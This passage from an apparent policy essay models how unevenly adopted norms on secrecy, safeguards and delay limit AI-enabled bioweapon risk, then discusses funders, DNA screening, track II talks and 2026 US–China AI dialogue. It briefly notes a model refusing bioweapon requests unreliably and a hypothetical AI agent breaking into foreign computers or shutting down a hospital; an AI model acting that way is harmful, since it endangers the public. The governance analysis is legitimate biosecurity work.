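In the secrecy example, each of ten groups could publish the same hazardous result. If each withholds it with probability 0.95, the chance that it stays unpublished is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If two of the groups do not accept the norm and withhold with probability 0.5, the chance falls to:

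0.95⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 0.17

For routine safeguards, suppose each group has its own model and may or may not restrict access to it. If all ten withhold unsafe versions with probability 0.5, the expected number of unsafe releases is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If eight of them improve to 0.95, the number is:

(8 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.5) = 1.4

In the last example, which concerns delay, each active group releases hazardous methods at an average rate of 0.2 a year. Ten active groups therefore have a combined rate of 2 a year, and the first release comes after half a year on average. If eight of them stop altogether, the combined rate falls to 0.4 a year and the average wait rises to 2.5 years.

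| | No group adopts | Eight of ten adopt | All ten adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a result stays secret | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Expected unsafe releases | 5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Average years to first release | 0.5 | 2.5 | No release |

Uneven adoption weakens secrecy most. When eight groups adopt the norms, the safeguards norm achieves 80% of the reduction in expected unsafe releases that full adoption would bring, while the secrecy norm achieves only about 28% of the possible gain in the chance of secrecy. This is because secrecy requires every group to comply, so its chance is the product of the groups' probabilities of complying, while the expected number of unsafe releases is a sum across groups. If one group's probability of complying drops from 0.95 to 0.5, the chance of secrecy falls by almost half, but the expected number of unsafe releases rises by only 0.45.

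Delay still has some value, but even with an average wait of 2.5 years, two active groups leave a one-in-three chance of a release within the first year. If the eight adopters each cut their rate to 0.02 releases a year instead of stopping, the average wait falls to 1.8 years. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it, as DNA suppliers did when they updated their screening before the *Science* study appeared.

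Real groups do not decide independently, because they read the same papers and go to the same meetings. They are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes and show restraint at the same time. If ten groups each had a 0.95 chance of withholding a result and always made the same decision, the result would stay secret with probability 0.95, compared with 0.60 if they decided independently. Rivalry could make unsafe releases more common. If the eight careful groups saw the other two win grants and attention for the models they released, and their own rate of withholding fell to 0.8, the expected number of unsafe releases would rise from 1.4 to 2.6.

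The safeguards example also assumes that each unsafe release does separate harm. That is reasonable if the models have different abilities, but much less so if one can substitute for another. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did. When models are interchangeable, a norm on safeguards becomes as fragile as one on secrecy, because a single unrestricted model is enough to do the harm.

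When venues choose what to require, they can allow for some countries not adopting the rule. Rules that reduce many separate hazards, such as a requirement to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders, remain useful if two countries out of ten ignore them. A rule that works only if nobody releases a particular file is much riskier.

### Why scientists in a divided world might stop complying

The examples so far have treated each group's behaviour as fixed, but scientists also respond to what venues demand. Suppose access to good venues is worth 5 to a scientist on some arbitrary scale, and following a safeguard costs her 2 in time, money and lost credit. If a share s of the venues that are useful to her require the safeguard, refusing it costs her 5 × s. She complies when:

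5 × s > 2, or s > 0.4

Now suppose scientists in two blocs of countries all use the same venues, and 60% of those venues require the safeguard. A scientist in either bloc would lose 5 × 0.6 = 3 by refusing, so both blocs comply.

If the blocs separate, each relies on its own venues. In one bloc, 90% of venues require the safeguard, the penalty for refusing is 4.5, and scientists comply. In the other, only 10% require it, the penalty is 0.5, and scientists stop complying. If the blocs are equal in size, a worldwide survey could find that half of all venues require the safeguard, which is still above the 40% threshold, even though half of all scientists ignore it.

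This can happen even if no venue closes or changes its rules. Suppose a scientist has ten equally useful venues, and six require the safeguard. If her university stops counting papers from three of those six, three of her remaining seven venues require it, and that share, 0.43, is still high enough for her to comply. If the university stops counting papers from one more of the six, the share falls to 0.33 and she no longer has enough reason to comply. The Chinese association that stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as evidence in its own project applications did this on a small scale.

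Making the safeguard less burdensome could also keep the second bloc in. In the model, at a share of 0.1, scientists would comply if the safeguard's burden on them were less than 0.5 instead of 2. A free hosting service for restricted models, or software that filtered training data automatically, might do more there than another resolution urging journals to act. Someone would have to pay for these tools, and scientists in the second bloc would have to trust whoever ran them.

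A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes a venue always notices when an author breaks the rule. If it notices half the time, the expected loss from refusing is 5 × 0.5 × s, and the threshold doubles to 0.8. Even the shared venues, at 0.6, would then fail to secure compliance in either bloc. This strengthens the case for requirements that an editor can check, such as naming the DNA supplier.

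The model leaves out conscience. Many scientists would follow a sensible safeguard because they do not want to help anyone make a weapon, and some would ignore it whatever the penalty. The model describes the people in between, who find the rule a nuisance but care about their careers. Nobody has measured how many AI-biology researchers are in this group, or how much the safeguard would bother them and how much the venues matter to them.

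### Support from funders and DNA suppliers

A funder can give scientists a reason to comply that does not depend on venues, and can act before a project starts. In the bloc where a scientist loses only 0.5 from refusal, a grant condition worth more than 1.5 to her would restore compliance, much as conditions on NIH grants gave the Asilomar rules most of their force.

Most public funders are national, so NIH can influence a laboratory in Boston far more easily than one in Shanghai. Foreign pressure on a Chinese funder could also make the norm look like American policy. Support would have to come from the second bloc's own funders, which would need a reason to provide it. He Jiankui's punishment shows that a state can turn a scientific norm into law after an embarrassing scandal, but waiting for a scandal is a poor way to establish norms for pathogen research.

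DNA suppliers act later than journals, when somebody tries to turn a design into a physical sequence. Trade can spread screening from one bloc to the other. A supplier that screens can refuse a dangerous order even from a customer who has never submitted to a journal and does not care about its rules.

However, customers can divide an order between several firms. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises an August 2026 report by RAND, an American research institute. The report points out that a person who tries several AI models, DNA suppliers and equipment vendors may look harmless to each, though their combined records would show a worrying pattern. Finding such patterns requires a central system for sharing information, which no company can provide alone.

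Within one country, a government agency could run that system. It would be much harder to run across rival countries, because a list of who orders which DNA also reveals what a nation's companies and laboratories are working on. Suppliers might agree to share less, such as an alert that several of them had refused the same customer. Even that would need rules on who could see the alert and how an innocent customer could have it withdrawn.

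### Unofficial dialogues between scientists

Specialists from rival countries also meet privately to discuss subjects their governments are not ready to negotiate. Diplomats call these unofficial talks "track II" dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought experts together since 2019 to discuss AI and national security. They say the meetings helped prepare the way for official talks in Geneva in May 2024, but they were writing to urge more dialogue, so they had a reason to stress its successes.

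Those official talks were about military uses of AI, but biology has since come up in the unofficial ones. In *From Geneva*, a 2026 Brookings podcast, the host and R. David Edelman discuss shared concerns about AI-enabled biological and cyber risks. Edelman has taken part in a track II dialogue for seven years. Brookings also published a report that year on a common understanding of the AI risks posed by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

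Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that when people repeatedly work on a technical task together, they become more predictable to each other and may develop a habit of trust. That trust can gradually change what they regard as proper behaviour. For biological models, the task might be to agree on a test for whether a model can predict immune escape. Scientists in both countries could run the test at home and compare methods without exchanging the models.

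Friendly contact has limits, as the Soviet delegation to Asilomar showed. Participants may not know what their government is doing, or may not be free to say. Track II participants are also few and fairly senior, so a doctoral student training a protein model is unlikely to hear what they agreed unless a journal, funder or university turns it into a rule.

Some meetings on AI and biology leave out the countries where a norm is weakest. In February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held a workshop beside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, report that its participants came from advanced industrial economies. They favoured "if–then" thresholds, under which a measurable test result would trigger a particular safeguard. These could suit rival countries, which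 could agree on the trigger without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is. But scientists elsewhere could reasonably ask why they had no part in choosing the thresholds.

### Is biology on the US–China agenda?

The United States and China agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that analysts had named AI-designed bioweapons as a concern both leaders shared. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

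*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials had announced plans for a line of communication about AI incidents.

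Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said future US-China discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of biological and cyber weapons capabilities to non-state actors. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue and called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, but the remarks the paper quotes do not mention biology.

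By November the stated aims were more general. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech before the next summit, said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in control. He also expected them to set up the channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same aims, and neither account mentions biology.

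Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI, as Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The Chinese account included a general promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

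Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, counts it as the second, after a September meeting led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. An American official has said the dialogue could take up biology, but there is no public commitment from both governments to do so.

The incident channel may not help much with biology either. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists expect it to carry notices of accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or shutting down a hospital. The analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. A leak of restricted data on altered viruses could reasonably count as a serious incident, but only if the definition is written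 with biology in mind. A journal editor worried about a manuscript would not ordinarily have access to the channel.

The dialogue could help scientific venues most through its work on testing. If the two governments recognised the same test for dangerous biological abilities, a conference could require every author to report the result, and Chinese and American researchers would have less reason to see the test as a rival's invention. The emphasis on non-state actors also makes agreement easier, because neither government wants terrorists to have a pandemic virus, but it leaves out the possibility that one of the governments is itself the danger.

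### When the risk comes from a state

RAND's report argues that preventing misuse requires different methods for different actors. A person with little money may give up if a supplier refuses an order or a model refuses to answer. Well-resourced groups such as states "might be immune to access controls" because they can train their own models, make their own DNA and employ virologists who already know what a chatbot would tell a beginner.

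The argument explains why even a well-observed norm would have done little to stop the Soviet programme. It also fits the secrecy example, in which a capable group outside the norm does most of the damage. RAND sensibly says only that states might be immune. A government with a weak biotechnology industry could still save years by downloading a good foreign model or copying a published method, so restrictions could slow it down even if they could not stop it.

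For capable states, RAND recommends deterrence by making an attack look riskier and less likely to achieve anything. Threats of retaliation could add to that risk, but only if investigators could identify the attacker. Vaccines, disease surveillance and rapid treatment would reduce what an attacker could hope to gain. Journals and conferences can't threaten a government, but they can publish research that improves those defences. Some of that research will itself be dual-use, so strict limits on it could weaken the defences that RAND's strategy relies on.

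Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told RAND (2026) that no single intervention would be bulletproof. Her team therefore proposes nine overlapping measures to detect, disrupt or deter an attacker. They planned for disasters at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, so even a small reduction in their probability would matter a good deal. On this view, a scientific norm that stops some individuals can be worth having, even if a hostile state would ignore it.

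Governments may also start weapons programmes because they misjudge each other. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* warned in September 2026 that perceptions of AI's capabilities may drive the risk of bioweapons more than the actual capabilities do. A government that believed a rival was using AI to design pathogens might secretly begin similar work, even if the rival's models were not very good. Soviet security officers encouraged a similar belief when they told scientists that the United States had never stopped making biological weapons.

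Managed access could add to that suspicion. A government whose scientists cannot get into a restricted database of altered viruses may see a weapons project, even if the people who run it consider it responsible science. The hosts could publicly describe what they hold, explain why they restrict it, and let foreign scientists apply on the same terms as their own. A hostile government might still not believe them, because the BWC has no inspectors who could check.
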